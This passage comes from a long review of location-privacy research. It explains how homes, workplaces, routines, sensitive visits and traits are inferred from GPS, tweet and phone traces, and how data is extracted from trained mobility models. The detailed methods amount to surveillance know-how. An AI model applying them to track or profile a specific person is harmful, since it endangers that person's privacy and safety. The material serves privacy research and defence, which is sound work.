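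A different error occurs when someone has two homes, because a rule that returns only one must miss the other. If Mara spent 16 of the 28 nights at her partner's, that cell would have 1,536 night readings and her own at most 1,152. The rule would then miss the address where she is registered and keeps her belongings.

### Krumm's test on 172 drivers

In *Inference Attacks on Location Tracks*, Microsoft researcher Krumm (2007) used GPS readings to infer drivers' names and checked the results against the truth. The data covered at least two weeks for each of 172 drivers, who were colleagues and their adult family members. A receiver on the dashboard recorded a position about every six seconds, only while the car was moving.

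Krumm split each record into trips wherever two readings were more than five minutes apart. He kept trips with at least ten readings, a length of at least 1 km and a speed that reached 25 miles per hour at some point. He then tried four rules for finding the home:

- Last Destination takes the final stop before 3 a.m. each day and uses the median of those positions.
- Weighted Median gives each reading a weight equal to the time until the next one, so a car parked overnight counts heavily.
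- Largest Cluster groups trip destinations until the nearest groups are more than 100 meters apart, and picks the biggest.
- Best Time learns from the drivers' real addresses at which hours people tend to be home, and uses the readings from the likeliest hours.

He entered each estimated position into a commercial reverse geocoder, a service that converts coordinates into street addresses. To find a name, he searched a free online phone directory and took the listing nearest the position.

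| Rule | Median error | Correct addresses | Correct names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last Destination | 60.7 m | 22 (12.8%) | 8 (4.7%) |
| Weighted Median | 66.6 m | 20 (11.6%) | 9 (5.2%) |
| Largest Cluster | about 66.6 m | 19 (11.0%) | 9 (5.2%) |
| Best Time | 2,390.2 m | 6 (3.5%) | 2 (1.2%) |

Best Time did worst even though it was trained on the true addresses. A likely reason is that the receivers recorded almost nothing while cars were parked, so the readings from the hours when people were most likely to be home came from rare late-night drives.

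Krumm's rules located drivers' homes well, and most of the failures came later, in matching those locations to addresses and names. The geocoder estimated house numbers by spacing them evenly between street corners, and it matched only 1.2 percent of readings to the driver's own address, far less than the share of time people spend at home. The directory was just as weak, listing 33 percent of the drivers' real addresses under the driver's name. It had no entry for 43 percent and a different name for 11 percent, and the other 13 percent were in multi-unit buildings. Even if every home had been located perfectly, the directory would have named only about 57 of the 172 drivers. Some drivers also parked away from home or in garages that blocked the signal.

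The 5 percent figure thus mostly reflects the directories available in 2007. In *Agentic AI-Powered Re-Identification*, Thees, Müller and Templ (2026) repeated the chain with AI agents that search the web, and named 18 of 43 consenting people in Switzerland, or 42 percent. They simulated the traces around the participants' real homes and workplaces, so finding those places was easier than with Krumm's data. Large apartment buildings remained an obstacle, because the same coordinates lead to every resident.

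### Homes and clinics in public tweets

Drakonakis, Ilia and colleagues (2019), in *Please Forget Where I Was Last Summer*, used only public tweets and free online services, whereas Krumm needed a receiver in every car. Their program, LPAuditor, converts the coordinates of each geotagged tweet to a postal address and groups the tweets by address. It then merges small groups into a larger one whose center is within 50 meters, because a person who tweets from the doorstep or the backyard may appear to be next door.

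To find a user's home, LPAuditor takes the five groups with activity on the most weekends and chooses the one whose tweets cover the widest range of hours. To find the workplace, it looks for a place that the user tweets from week after week during a regular shift. It works out each user's shift instead of assuming office hours, and allows for night shifts that end by 07:00. It discards places where daily activity often lasts more than ten hours. Idris's hospital would pass this test if he tweeted from it.

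LPAuditor found the right home for 92.5 percent of 2,047 American Twitter users, and the right workplace for 55.6 percent of the 390 whose workplace researchers could identify. Two researchers had spent over six weeks reading tweets to establish the true locations, starting from phrases such as "I'm home". Workplaces are harder to find because people tweet less at work and a regular coffee shop can look much like an office. Users who announce that they are home might also be easier to locate than others, so the researchers checked LPAuditor's results for 100 other users by hand. They confirmed 89 of the homes and could not judge the other 11. They confirmed 45 of the workplaces, rejected 30 and could not judge 25.

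Krumm's Last Destination rule found 73.3 percent of homes among the 1,004 heaviest geotaggers and 64.8 percent among the 1,043 lighter ones, while LPAuditor found 92.2 and 92.9 percent. Most of that lead came from merging nearby groups. Without merging, LPAuditor's rule found 73.7 and 69.3 percent. Drakonakis and colleagues did not apply the older rules to the merged groups, so the comparison reflects the clustering more than the choice of hours.

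The same data exposed visits to sensitive places. Of the 2,047 users, 71 percent had tweeted from within 25 meters of a venue connected with health, religion, or sex and nightlife. Being near a clinic does not prove a visit or show its purpose, so LPAuditor also searched the tweets for related words and flagged 545 places. Reading the tweets by hand confirmed 438 of them, 375 of which concerned health. One user complained about blood tests, and the coordinates placed that user at a rehab center.

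Many of these users had never chosen to publish an exact position. For almost five years, until April 2015, Twitter's apps attached the phone's GPS coordinates to tweets that the user had tagged only with a city. Neither the app nor the website displayed the coordinates, but Twitter supplied them to any program that requested the tweets through its public API. The share of tweets with a coarse location tag that carried exact coordinates fell from 99.9 percent before April 2015 to 2.85 percent afterward, but the old coordinates were still available when Drakonakis and colleagues published their study.

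When the researchers used only tweets sent at least four weeks after the change, LPAuditor found 130 homes instead of 1,895. The shorter period may explain part of the drop, but most users had stopped posting coordinates once they had a choice. LPAuditor found the homes of 48 percent of the 271 users who still posted them.

### What later methods improved

Later work has concentrated on gaps in the data. De Sojo and colleagues built an algorithm called HoWDe, which first reduces each hour to the place where the person spent most of it. For every night it then calculates

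share of night at place x = hours recorded at x ÷ hours with any record, from midnight to 06:00

HoWDe calculates the share of a night's recorded hours that a phone spent at each location. If a phone recorded only two hours one night, both at home, the home's share is 100 percent, whereas a count of hours would give that night little weight. HoWDe drops nights with too little data, averages the shares over a moving window of about four weeks, and picks the location with the highest average if it passes a threshold. The moving window also lets the algorithm detect when someone changes home or job.

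For people who had reported their own addresses, a rule based on weekday nights from 22:00 to 06:00 identified the correct home 82 percent of the time. HoWDe was right 93 percent of the time with a lenient threshold and 97 percent with a strict one. But the strict version gave no answer in 39 percent of cases, so it found the correct home in about 60 percent of all cases, compared with 89 percent for the lenient version. For workplaces, HoWDe was right 84 to 88 percent of the time, compared with 60 percent for the simple rule.

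A second test used data that a commercial location company had collected in 2020 from 500 phones in five middle-income countries. It better shows what a broker's customer could do. The simple rule found 71 percent of homes, and lenient HoWDe found 72 percent. The strict version reached 88 percent but gave no answer for 40 percent of people. These figures are less certain because experts had inferred the correct answers from the same traces and satellite images, and pandemic restrictions had disrupted normal routines.

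When real addresses are unavailable, a map can still reveal some errors in the detected homes. *Where diverse populations gather* applied HoWDe to Swedish phone data and found a home for 71.4 percent of devices, but only 85.2 percent of those homes were within 50 meters of a residential building.

*Design and Validation of a Grid-based Home Detection via Stay-Time (GHOST) Software* (Recalde, Sameen and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that identifies homes by the time spent in each grid cell instead of the number of location readings, because a phone in heavy use can produce a burst of readings somewhere its owner barely stopped. The average error was 22 meters for ten volunteers and 787 meters for a test group from Boston. GHOST measures time as the span between the first and last reading in a cell, so a bar that someone visited on the first and last nights of the data could outscore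 their home.

The researchers also deleted all nighttime readings and used only those from weekend days. The average error fell to 14 meters for the eight volunteers who still had enough data, and to 382 meters in Boston. Switching a phone off at night therefore does little to hide a home if the phone still records location on weekend days.

Sparse data offers more protection, though not reliably. Krumm cites an earlier study of drivers near Detroit in which taking a reading every four minutes instead of every minute cut the share of plausible homes found from 85 to 40 percent. In *Evaluation of home detection algorithms on mobile phone data* (2021), Pappalardo, Ferres and colleagues compared three kinds of phone company record for 65 employees in Chile whose addresses they knew. Call records, which exist only when someone makes or receives a call, gave considerably worse results than the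 denser records of internet use and network contact. With call records, two rules for identifying homes agreed on a person's home only 35 percent of the time on average. But for some kinds of record, a small fraction of the data was enough to identify homes reasonably accurately.

### From places to a routine

Once an analyst has labelled home and work in a location trace, the trace shows when the person leaves and arrives and which nights they spend away. People rarely follow one fixed timetable. De Sojo and colleagues sorted people's days into six patterns of time at home, such as days spent mostly at home and days away during business hours, and the median person's days fell into five of the six. An analyst can still calculate how often Mara is away from home at 10:00 on a Tuesday, which a burglar or stalker would want to know.

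A change in routine is informative too. De Sojo and colleagues estimated regional employment in six European countries from the share of people whose workplace stayed the same for at least 30 days, and their estimates correlated moderately to strongly with official figures. Applied to one person, the same measure could suggest that they had lost their job before they told anyone. Knowing someone's home and workplace can also help to identify them. In *How Tough Is Location Anonymization?*, Mishra, Cunche and Arcolezi (2026) found that a few anchor places were often enough to single someone out in pseudonymous data from 100,000 phone users in Japan.

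## Filling the gaps in a trajectory and predicting the next place

An analyst who knows someone's home, workplace and usual hours still doesn't know where they were for much of the day. In *Limits of Predictability in Human Mobility*, Song, Qu and colleagues (2010) studied three months of call records, which gave no location for the typical user in about 70 percent of hours. Trajectory recovery estimates where someone was during such gaps, and next-place prediction estimates where they will go. Both tasks involve guessing a missing entry in a sequence of places, so similar models can do both. Recovery is usually easier because the analyst also knows where the person was afterward.

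### Rebuilding movement between records

The simplest method draws a straight line between two known positions. Xu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *GeoGen*, use it to prepare check-ins for a model that generates synthetic traces. If someone was at position xₐ at time a and at x_b at time b, the estimate for a time t in between is

x(t) = xₐ + (t − a) / (b − a) · (x_b − xₐ)

The formula assumes constant speed and no stops. If Mara took the ferry terminal road around the bay to visit a friend on the far shore, it would estimate her position as being in the water.

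A better estimate starts from what was physically possible. Someone could have visited place x for a stay of length s only if

travel time from a to x + s + travel time from x to b ≤ time between the two records

On the morning of her dentist appointment, Mara's phone recorded her at home at 09:00 and 11:30 but missed the trip. If the appointment lasted half an hour and she traveled at 30 km/h, the dentist could be anywhere within 30 km of her home. One more reading at home at 10:15 would reduce that radius to about 11 km and the search area to about a seventh. *Recovering Individual-Level Activity Sequences from Location-Based Service Data* (2025) describes the same effect in app data, where missing sightings widen the range of possible paths and stops.

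Road maps narrow the range further. If two readings lie on opposite banks of a river with one bridge, the person must have crossed the bridge. Unexplained time also suggests a stop. When a drive home that normally takes 20 minutes takes 55, the driver had 35 minutes for a stop, and a model can rank the venues along the route by how often other people stop there at that hour. *Enhancing Large Language Models for Mobility Analytics with Semantic Location Tokenization* (2025) explains that, without a road map, a method has to learn from past movements which places tend to follow one another.

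*AttnMove* (2021) estimates a person's missing locations from the known points of the same day and from earlier days. It uses attention, which weights each known point by its relevance to the missing one. On one dataset, a baseline that used only a person's history identified 47 percent of the missing locations, with an average error of 1.6 km. A version of AttnMove that ignored history identified 74 percent, with an error of 1.1 km. On a harder dataset, the baseline identified 25 percent and this version 39 percent. Adding history improved AttnMove's results, but the same day's records mattered more.

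Among newer systems, *TRACE* (2026) uses a diffusion model, which refines random noise step by step into a plausible path through the known points. Its developers adapted the model to long and uneven gaps. In *Can Compact Open-Weight Large Language Models Recover Mobility Events from Incomplete Trajectories?*, Wang (2026) deleted the records near one or both airports from 30 air trips and asked two small language models to recover the flights. The most explicit of four prompts gave the best results, though the sample was small.

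A recovered position is a guess, but in a finished dataset it can look like a recorded one. *Secrets Everywhere* (Kouam, Boyadzhiev and Rieck, 2026) filled missing night hours in its data with each person's inferred home and missing office hours with their inferred workplace. That is reasonable for research on prediction, but if someone used the data to check where a person slept on a particular date, an unrecorded night elsewhere would appear as a night at home.

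### From Markov chains to language models

A Markov chain predicts the next place by counting past moves:

P(next place is j | current place is i) = moves from i to j ÷ all moves from i

If Mara has left the climbing gym 40 times, going home 28 times, to her partner's building 8 times and to a café 4 times, a first-order Markov chain gives a 70 percent probability that she will go home next. It doesn't account for the time of day or where she was before the gym. A second-order chain uses her last two places, so it can distinguish evenings when she came to the gym from work from those when she came from home, but many pairs of places occur too rarely for reliable estimates.

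Recurrent neural networks process a sequence one step at a time and keep a running summary of it. The LSTM is a version designed to retain information for longer. DeepMove, published in 2018, adds attention over earlier days, so a user's movements last Tuesday evening can inform the prediction for this Tuesday. Transformers rely on attention throughout. GETNext, a transformer, also uses a map of the flows between places in all users' trajectories, which supplies likely moves for users with little history of their own.

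Kouam and colleagues trained several of these models on three public datasets. The table shows the percentage of half-hour steps for which a model's top prediction was correct.

| Data | Number of places | Second-order Markov chain | LSTM with 72 hours of history | DeepMove, best version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shenzhen, cell towers | 965 | 91.3 | 90.0 | 92.7 |
| Shanghai, cell towers | 2,939 | 76.2 | 78.0 | 84.6 |
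| YJMob100K, Japan, 500 m squares | 30,785 | 22.5 | 18.8 | 20.2 |

The choice of data affected the scores far more than the choice of model, and in Japan the Markov chain scored highest. The comparison favors simple methods because each model trained on only 2,000 three-day trajectories. Filling in nights and office hours by rule also raises the scores, because a stay at home that a rule inserted is easy to predict.

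Models predict check-ins less accurately because check-ins list only visits to particular venues, with no long runs of the same place. The usual benchmarks come from Foursquare (New York and Tokyo) and Gowalla (California and Nevada). On a Foursquare dataset, Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Where Have You Been?*, found that a basic recurrent network's first guess was right 24 percent of the time and GETNext's 34 percent. On Gowalla data the figures were 10 and 16 percent. In *Zero-Shot Human Mobility Forecasting via Large Language Model with Hierarchical Reasoning* (2025), a method built on a language model reached 34.4 percent in New York, 31.4 percent in Tokyo and 27.3 percent in California. Studies prepare these datasets differently, so small gaps between papers mean little. On the Foursquare data, GETNext's ten best guesses included the right venue 71 percent of the time, and someone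 looking for a person could check ten venues.

According to *LLMs for Human Mobility* (Gao and Wu, 2026), a main reason for using language models is their knowledge of what places are for. But a venue's identifier in a dataset has no meaning to such a model. ANCHOR, the system presented in *Category-Anchored Large Language Models for Next POI Recommendation* (Bai, Zeng and colleagues, 2026), therefore has the language model predict only a category, such as a restaurant or a train station. It then collects candidate venues from the most likely categories, the user's past visits and the user's general preferences, and a separate component ranks them. ANCHOR beat earlier methods on three check-in datasets. Its design implies that a language model may correctly predict that someone is about to visit a clinic without being able to tell which one.

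Mobility foundation models train on data from many cities. *UniMove* (2025) compares predicting the next location to predicting the next word, and uses one model for several cities. *Breaking Data Silos* (2025) reports that a shared model for American cities outperformed models trained on each city alone. *MoveFM-R* (2025) tests its model on a city absent from the training data. In Chicago, Seattle and Washington, it was more accurate than a DeepMove model trained on the city's full local dataset. A company therefore no longer needs a large local archive to predict movements in a new city, though it still needs the person's recent locations.

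General knowledge about cities is a weaker substitute for movement data. In *Do LLMs Know Your Neighborhood?*, Abrar, Awasthi and colleagues (2026) gave language models only demographic and building data for American neighborhoods and asked whether residents' mobility was low, neutral or high on various measures. The best language model was right 43.5 percent of the time, compared with 58.0 percent for models trained on local examples. The language models tended to apply the same broad assumptions about social groups in every city.

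Next-place prediction already runs in a consumer product. *Guess Where You Go* (Zhai, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes a language model that does this on the homepage of Amap, Alibaba's map app. The company trained it on users' trajectories written out as text, after removing identifying details. In one sample entry, a user goes to work at 7 a.m., searches for a restaurant at 6 p.m. and navigates home at 9 p.m. In live tests, click-through rates were about 6 percent higher than with the previous system. Clicks show that users found the suggestions useful, but not that the model predicted where they would have gone anyway.

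### How predictable people are

Song and colleagues asked how accurate the best possible model could be. They began with entropy, S, which measures in bits how uncertain a person's next location is, given the full sequence of their earlier locations. S is zero when that sequence always determines the next location. Later studies usually estimate S by compressing the sequence, because repetitive sequences compress well.

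Suppose a model guesses right with probability p. Two kinds of uncertainty remain. Whether the guess is right accounts for H(p) bits, and when it is wrong, the person could be at any of the other N − 1 places they visit, which accounts for at most log₂(N − 1) bits. Together these must cover S, so the highest possible accuracy is the p that solves

S = H(p) + (1 − p) log₂(N − 1), where H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

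With S = 0.8 bits, the most common value in their data, and N = 50 places, log₂ 49 is 5.61. Then p = 0.93 gives 0.37 + 0.07 × 5.61 = 0.76, slightly below S, and p = 0.92 gives 0.40 + 0.08 × 5.61 = 0.85, slightly above it. The solution is about 0.926, which rounds to 0.93. The number of places matters little at this entropy, since 22 places would give 0.91 and 76 places 0.93.

The 93 percent figure is for predicting a person's location in the next hour to within the area of one cell tower, about 3 square kilometers. Most of that accuracy comes from routine, since naming the place where a person usually is at that hour of the week was right about 70 percent of the time, and about 90 percent at night. The result also depends on extrapolating each person's entropy from incomplete records, a method the researchers checked on 100 people with hourly data.

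Ikanovic and Mollgaard (2016), in *An alternative approach to the limits of predictability in human mobility*, used up to three years of phone positions from 604 participants, mostly students, in Copenhagen to separate staying from moving. Their simplest rule predicts that a person will be in the same place at the next time step. This rule approaches 100 percent accuracy as the steps get shorter or the map squares get larger, because hardly anyone leaves a large square within a minute. They then removed repeated positions so that only moves to a different place counted.

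| What the model must predict | Source | Upper limit | Accuracy of a simple rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cell tower area in the next hour | Song and colleagues | 93% | 70%, usual place for that hour |
| 1.7 km square in the next hour | Ikanovic and Mollgaard | 95.5% | 88.3%, stays put |
| Next place after a move | Ikanovic and Mollgaard | 71.1% | 39.8%, Markov chain |

The limit on predictability differs between datasets. *Dynamic predictability and activity-location contexts in human mobility* found an entropy of about 5 bits per move, equivalent to an even choice among 32 places, whereas 0.8 bits is equivalent to a choice among fewer than two. For check-ins on the Weeplaces app, *Contrasting social and non-social sources of predictability in human mobility* (2021) puts the typical limit at about 50 percent.

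Published predictability limits can also be wrong. *Ineffectiveness of Dictionary Coding to Infer Predictability Limits of Human Mobility* (2018) shows that the compression method overestimates entropy when a trace is short, which makes the limit too low. The method also ignores when visits happen. *A refined maximum predictability for next location prediction with fusion knowledge* gives the example of a mail carrier who returns to one place at a fixed time and goes somewhere different in between. The returns can be predicted perfectly from the time, but the order of places alone understates how regular they are. If a model beats a published limit, either the estimate was wrong or the model used information that the estimate left out.

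### New places and infrequent users

The survey *Predicting Next Useful Location With Context-Awareness* (2024) cites a finding by Cuttone and colleagues that 20 to 25 percent of people's destinations are places they have never visited before. A model that chooses only among a person's past places therefore cannot exceed 75 to 80 percent accuracy. Data on other people's habits and friends' positions can help, and the survey cites an estimate that social ties explain 10 to 30 percent of movement. First visits are still the hardest trips to predict because there are so many possible new places. Some of them, such as a first visit to a doctor, a lawyer or a women's shelter, are among the most sensitive trips a person makes, and a phone that records its position will capture them even if no model predicted them.

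Models also have little data on people who seldom check in. Standard scores don't reflect this problem because every user in the test data must already have at least one sequence in the training data, as *A Comparative Study of Demonstration Selection* (2026) describes. Traveling far does not make people hard to predict. Song and colleagues found about the same limit on predictability for people who regularly covered hundreds of kilometers as for those who stayed within ten. In Copenhagen, the number of places a person chose among affected predictability more than distance did, and extroverts were slightly less predictable than others.

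### What a trained model reveals about the people in its data

A next-place model can leak facts about the people whose traces trained it. If only one person in a Markov chain's training data ever went from a certain gym to a certain clinic, the chain's count for that move is a record of their trip. Neural networks store such facts in a less readable form, but an attacker can still extract some of them. Data extraction attacks recover places or sequences from a model's outputs, and membership inference attacks test whether a particular person's data was in the training set.

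Cai and colleagues tested both against three next-place models trained on Foursquare and Gowalla check-ins. They assumed an attacker who can query the model under a target's user code and see its score for every venue. The attacker could be an advertiser with access to the model or an employee of the company. The employee could do this even after the company had deleted the training data, unless it had also removed that data's influence from the model (machine unlearning).

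One of their attacks looks for a person's most visited place. The researchers noticed that even meaningless queries tended to return this place. In a trial with ten users, 32.5 percent of queries built from random locations returned the user's most visited place, although most visited places made up only 18.7 percent of the users' records. Another attack starts from one place the person is known to have visited and reconstructs the sequence that followed. Both attacks succeeded far more often than random guessing, but sequences were harder to recover than single places, and long sequences were harder than short ones.

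For membership inference, the attacker trains substitute models on similar data, some with the target's record and some without it, and compares the real model's score with both groups:

Λ = probability of this score if the record was in the training data ÷ probability if it was not

A large Λ suggests that the record was in the training data. The test can therefore indicate that Mara has been to a particular clinic, even if she appears in no published dataset. The attacker needs a suitable substitute dataset, and Cai and colleagues attacked research models, not live services such as Google Maps. As a defense, they added random noise during training to give a formal privacy guarantee, but the share of cases in which the right venue was among the model's top ten guesses fell from 71 to 5 percent.

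Kouam and colleagues looked for memorization in individual trajectories. They compared each training trajectory with at least 100 others that the model had never processed, chosen because they had a similar pattern of movement but mostly passed through different places. They then calculated

preference = rank of the real trajectory by the model's likelihood ÷ number of comparison trajectories

A preference of 0.05 means that the model rated the real trajectory above about 95 percent of the lookalikes. If the model had memorized nothing, roughly 10 percent of trajectories should score below 0.1. For a simple LSTM, the share was 22 percent in Shanghai, 67 percent in Shenzhen and 89 percent in the Japanese data. Sparse training data may explain part of the Japanese figure, because two thousand trajectories cannot cover 30,785 map squares well, and a model gives a low likelihood to any lookalike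 that passes through squares missing from its training data. An attacker testing for membership could exploit the difference in likelihood whatever its cause.

Memorization was strongest for people with the most repetitive routines. Cai and colleagues found membership inference most effective for unusual data, such as places that few others visit and people with few check-ins. The two results are compatible because a rare place helps to show that a record was in the training data, while a repetitive routine is easy to reconstruct. Cai and colleagues also found sequences easier to extract for people who visited fewer distinct places.

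Kouam and colleagues simulated two attackers. One knows the first 6, 12 or 24 hours of a three-day trajectory and tries to reconstruct the rest, and the other knows a person's home and tries to find their workplace. The attackers tended to need fewer guesses when the model had memorized the trajectory more strongly. This relationship was clear in the Shanghai data and weaker in some of the other data.

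More accurate models generally leaked more in the tests by Cai and colleagues, but the newer audit by Kouam and colleagues found exceptions. In Shenzhen, the most accurate version of DeepMove was among the models that memorized least, while a very small network with 32 percent accuracy memorized most. A company can therefore sometimes reduce the risk without losing accuracy by choosing a different design. Kouam and colleagues left out language models because the ones used for mobility prediction had not trained on the traces in question. That reason does not apply to Amap's system, which did train on its users' trajectories.

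## Inferring activities and personal traits from places visited

A location trace shows where a phone was and when, but advertisers, insurers and stalkers often care more about what its owner was doing there. The usual first step is to match each stay to a point of interest (POI) and infer the activity from the venue's category. The match can be wrong, and even a correct match may lead to a wrong conclusion about the person.

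### From a coordinate to a venue

Suppose Mara's phone records a stay on a Tuesday morning. A clinic lies 20 meters from the recorded point, a café 40 meters and a gym 60 meters. The phone's position error follows a Gaussian (bell-shaped) curve with a standard deviation σ of 30 meters in each direction. Of all Tuesday-morning visits to these three venues, the clinic gets 50 percent, the café 40 percent and the gym 10 percent. The probability that Mara was at venue i is then

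P(i) = sᵢ · exp(−dᵢ² / 2σ²) ÷ Σⱼ sⱼ · exp(−dⱼ² / 2σ²)

Here d is the distance to a venue and s is its share of visits at that hour. Dividing by the sum over all candidate venues makes the probabilities add up to 1.

| Venue | Distance weight | Visit share | Product | Probability after one visit | After three visits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinic, 20 m | 0.801 | 0.5 | 0.400 | 69.2% | 93.5% |
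| Café, 40 m | 0.411 | 0.4 | 0.164 | 28.4% | 6.5% |
| Gym, 60 m | 0.135 | 0.1 | 0.014 | 2.3% | under 0.1% |

The result depends heavily on the positioning error. With an error of 10 meters, the clinic's probability would be 99.8 percent. With an error of 245 meters, typical for locating a phone by cell tower in a dense city, it would be 50 percent, which is just the clinic's share of visits.

The last column multiplies the evidence from three similar Tuesdays as if they were independent, but they probably aren't, because people have habits. If Mara goes to the same venue every Tuesday, the visit shares should count only once, and the clinic's probability is 90 percent. The position errors may also repeat, for example because a tall building reflects the satellite signal the same way each week. In that case the second and third readings add nothing, and the probability stays at 69 percent.

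The formula also divides 100 percent among the listed venues, even if the place Mara actually visited is not among them. If she was visiting a friend who lives above the clinic, the clinic still gets 69 percent. And if she did go to the clinic, she may have been a patient, a visitor or someone delivering a parcel.

### How often the match is right

Many researchers use a simpler rule. *Mobility-Embedded POIs* (2026) assigns a stay to the venue whose outline contains it, or failing that to the nearest venue center within 100 meters, and marks the rest as unknown. *What Personal Information Improves LLM-Based Next-Location Prediction?* (Wang, Carroll and colleagues, 2026) labels stays in Shenzhen, China, with the nearest POI within 50 meters. This gave 90.8 percent of stays a label, whether or not it was correct.

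In *POIFormer*, Saxena, Alkhadra and colleagues (2025) tested such labels on a simulation of 200,000 people in Los Angeles that records the true venue of every visit. They shifted each position by a random error with a standard deviation of roughly 5 to 20 meters. The nearest-venue rule identified the correct venue 26 percent of the time. Dense city centers can have more than 50 POIs within 100 meters, so a small position error often leads to the wrong venue.

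Their own model, also called POIFormer, identified the correct venue 72 percent of the time, and its top five guesses included it 97 percent of the time. It combines an estimate of how likely people in general are to visit each category of venue at that time and in that area with an estimate of which category fits the person's visits before and after the unknown one. The model receives the true categories of those other visits, whereas someone starting from raw coordinates would have to guess them too.

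Identifying the venue a person visited is much easier where venues are less dense. In data from 81 volunteers around Lausanne, Switzerland, choosing the nearest venue was right 90 percent of the time, or 69 percent after the researchers added extra position error. A person's privacy therefore depends partly on how many other venues are near the one they visited.

### What an attacker recovers from blurred locations

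Building a profile of someone may not require knowing the exact venues they visited. *Where You Go is Who You Are* (Wiedemann, Kounadi and colleagues, 2023) measured how well an attacker could infer the category of each place a person visited and use those categories to profile the person. The study's attacker is modeled on a broker who turns raw location data into profiles for advertisers or insurers. The attacker has the coordinates and times of one person's visits, a public database of points of interest, and labeled visits by other people to learn from.

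The data came from Foursquare, an app for checking in at venues, and covered 1,083 users in New York and 2,293 in Tokyo from April 2012 to February 2013. The researchers removed check-ins at home and work and sorted the rest into 12 categories, including dining, nightlife, retail, education and spiritual centers. This left about 300,000 user-place pairs.

For each pair, the attacker computes features from the map and the visit times. The map features include the categories of the 20 nearest POIs and the distance to the closest POI of each category within 200 meters. The time features include the hour, whether it was a weekend and how often the user came. XGBoost, an algorithm that combines many decision trees, then assigns a probability to each of the 12 categories. The main tests used people whose visits were not in the training data.

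To imitate imprecise positioning or deliberate protection, they replaced each position with a random point within a chosen radius. The table shows the results for a 100-meter radius and for a second test on Swiss tracking data. A "profile match" means that the person's real profile was among the five real profiles closest to the attacker's estimate.

| What the attacker uses | Foursquare: right category | Foursquare: profile match | Swiss tracking: right category | Swiss tracking: profile match |
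|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess weighted by frequency | 15.9% | 0.3% | 37.0% | 1.0% |
| Visit times only | 34.4% | 2.3% | 55.3% | 3.8% |
| Nearest POI | 45.9% | 18.3% | 45.3% | 0.9% |
| Surrounding POIs | 58.0% | 32.8% | 54.1% | 3.4% |
| Surrounding POIs and visit times | 61.6% | 40.4% | 61.8% | 6.5% |

Accuracy fell quickly as the radius grew. In New York, the full attack put 59 percent of places in the right category at 100 meters and 50 percent at 200 meters. Beyond 1 km the map hardly helped, but using visit times alone still gave 30 percent accuracy in New York and 39 percent in Tokyo. Blurring a position does not hide the time of a visit, which can help rule out categories. For example, a place that someone visits at 11 p.m. on Saturdays is unlikely to be a school.

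The recovered profile lists the shares of 12 place categories, such as 40 percent dining, 25 percent retail and 10 percent nightlife. An attacker can build it by counting the most probable category of each place or by averaging the probabilities across places. Suppose Mara visits ten places, and the model gives each a 60 percent chance of being a sports venue and a 40 percent chance of being a café. Counting gives a profile of 100 percent sports, while averaging gives 60 percent sports and 40 percent cafés. If she went to six sports venues and four cafés, the average is correct, although the attacker cannot tell which places were which. Averaging gave clearly better profiles in the experiment, especially when the positions were poor.

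Wiedemann and colleagues measured a profile's error as the distance between the estimated and the real shares:

E = √ Σ (p̂_c − p_c)²

Here p_c is the real share of category c and p̂_c is the estimated share. At 100 meters, the full attack had an average error of 0.124, compared with 0.235 for random guessing.

They also calculated how many times more likely the attacker was than a random guesser to match a person to the right profile. The median was 11 times with location errors of 100 meters, 3.7 at 200 meters and 2.1 at 400 meters. The paper's abstract describes a significant loss of privacy with errors of up to 200 meters, while its discussion calls the risk negligible at around 200 meters. The medians support the discussion for a typical user. They are less informative about users with unusual habits, and at 100 meters about a fifth of users were more than 250 times more likely to be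 matched than by chance.

The attack did not need local training data, as accuracy fell by only about 5 points when the researchers trained the model on other parts of the city. Map quality mattered more. Replacing Foursquare's points of interest with those from OpenStreetMap cut accuracy at 100 meters from 62 to 50 percent and profile matches from 40 to 16 percent.

Foursquare users chose to announce each visit in their data, and every visit was to a listed venue. The Swiss data is closer to what a phone records in the background. An app tracked participants for two to three months and estimated which of five broad categories each visit belonged to, and the participants corrected its estimates. The attack still did better than guessing on the Swiss data, but most of its advantage came from the visit times, and it rarely recovered a profile distinctive enough to match. Categories such as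 "leisure" are hard to locate on a map because leisure can happen anywhere.

### Income, age and other traits

Some researchers predict traits from a person's overall pattern of movement. Wang, Carroll and colleagues used a week of phone data from March 2024 for 5,000 Shenzhen residents, linked to records of their age, gender, occupation and income. They described each person's movements with 18 measures, such as how far the person ranged and how often they returned to the same places, and trained a classifier to predict each trait.

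The classifiers had an AUC (area under the curve) of 0.71 for income, 0.56 for gender, 0.56 for being 40 or older and 0.55 for white-collar work. For income, AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen person with above-median income gets a higher score than a randomly chosen person below the median. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect classifier 1. If the scores in both groups follow bell curves of equal width, an AUC of 0.71 corresponds to placing about 65 percent of people on the correct side of the median income. For gender, an AUC of 0.56 corresponds to classifying about 54 percent of people correctly.

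These results may understate what a trace reveals, because the 18 summary measures leave out most of its detail. They also depend on trait records that a data operator derived, rather than records the residents supplied.

Uğurel, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *On Predicting Sociodemographics from Mobility Signals*, had better information about who people were. They used travel diaries from household surveys of the Seattle region in 2017, 2019 and 2023, with more than 16,000 participants. Some links between personal traits and travel habits were strong. The number of children in a household, for example, had correlations of up to about 0.5 with habits such as trips to school. For gender, no correlation reached 0.08, so no single habit explained even 1 percent of the variation. Men biked somewhat more and women made more shopping trips, but knowing that a person shops often barely helps to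 predict that person's gender.

Other links between travel and personal traits hold only locally. In Seattle, people with higher incomes used more public transit, probably because many office workers commute downtown. A model that learned this pattern could misjudge incomes in a city where mainly poorer people take the bus. When Uğurel and colleagues trained on data from 2017 and 2019 and tested on data from 2023, their more detailed descriptions of travel helped less than when they mixed the years. The diaries also listed trip purposes and companions, which an analyst with phone data would have to infer first.

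A narrow sample can make personal traits look easier to predict than they are. According to *Privacy Threats and Protection Recommendations for the Use of Geosocial Network Data*, a 2016 study by Li and colleagues inferred age, gender and education from social network data and Wi-Fi traffic, but all the participants worked, studied or lived on one university campus. More than half had a bachelor's degree, and the sample included only three education levels.

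### Health, religion, politics and personality

Visits to a few places reveal a person's beliefs and illnesses more often than their overall routine does. These visits are easy to misinterpret. When Drakonakis and colleagues tested a program on public tweets, about one in five of the sensitive places it flagged was wrong or could not be confirmed, even though the tweets contained written clues that phone location data lacks.

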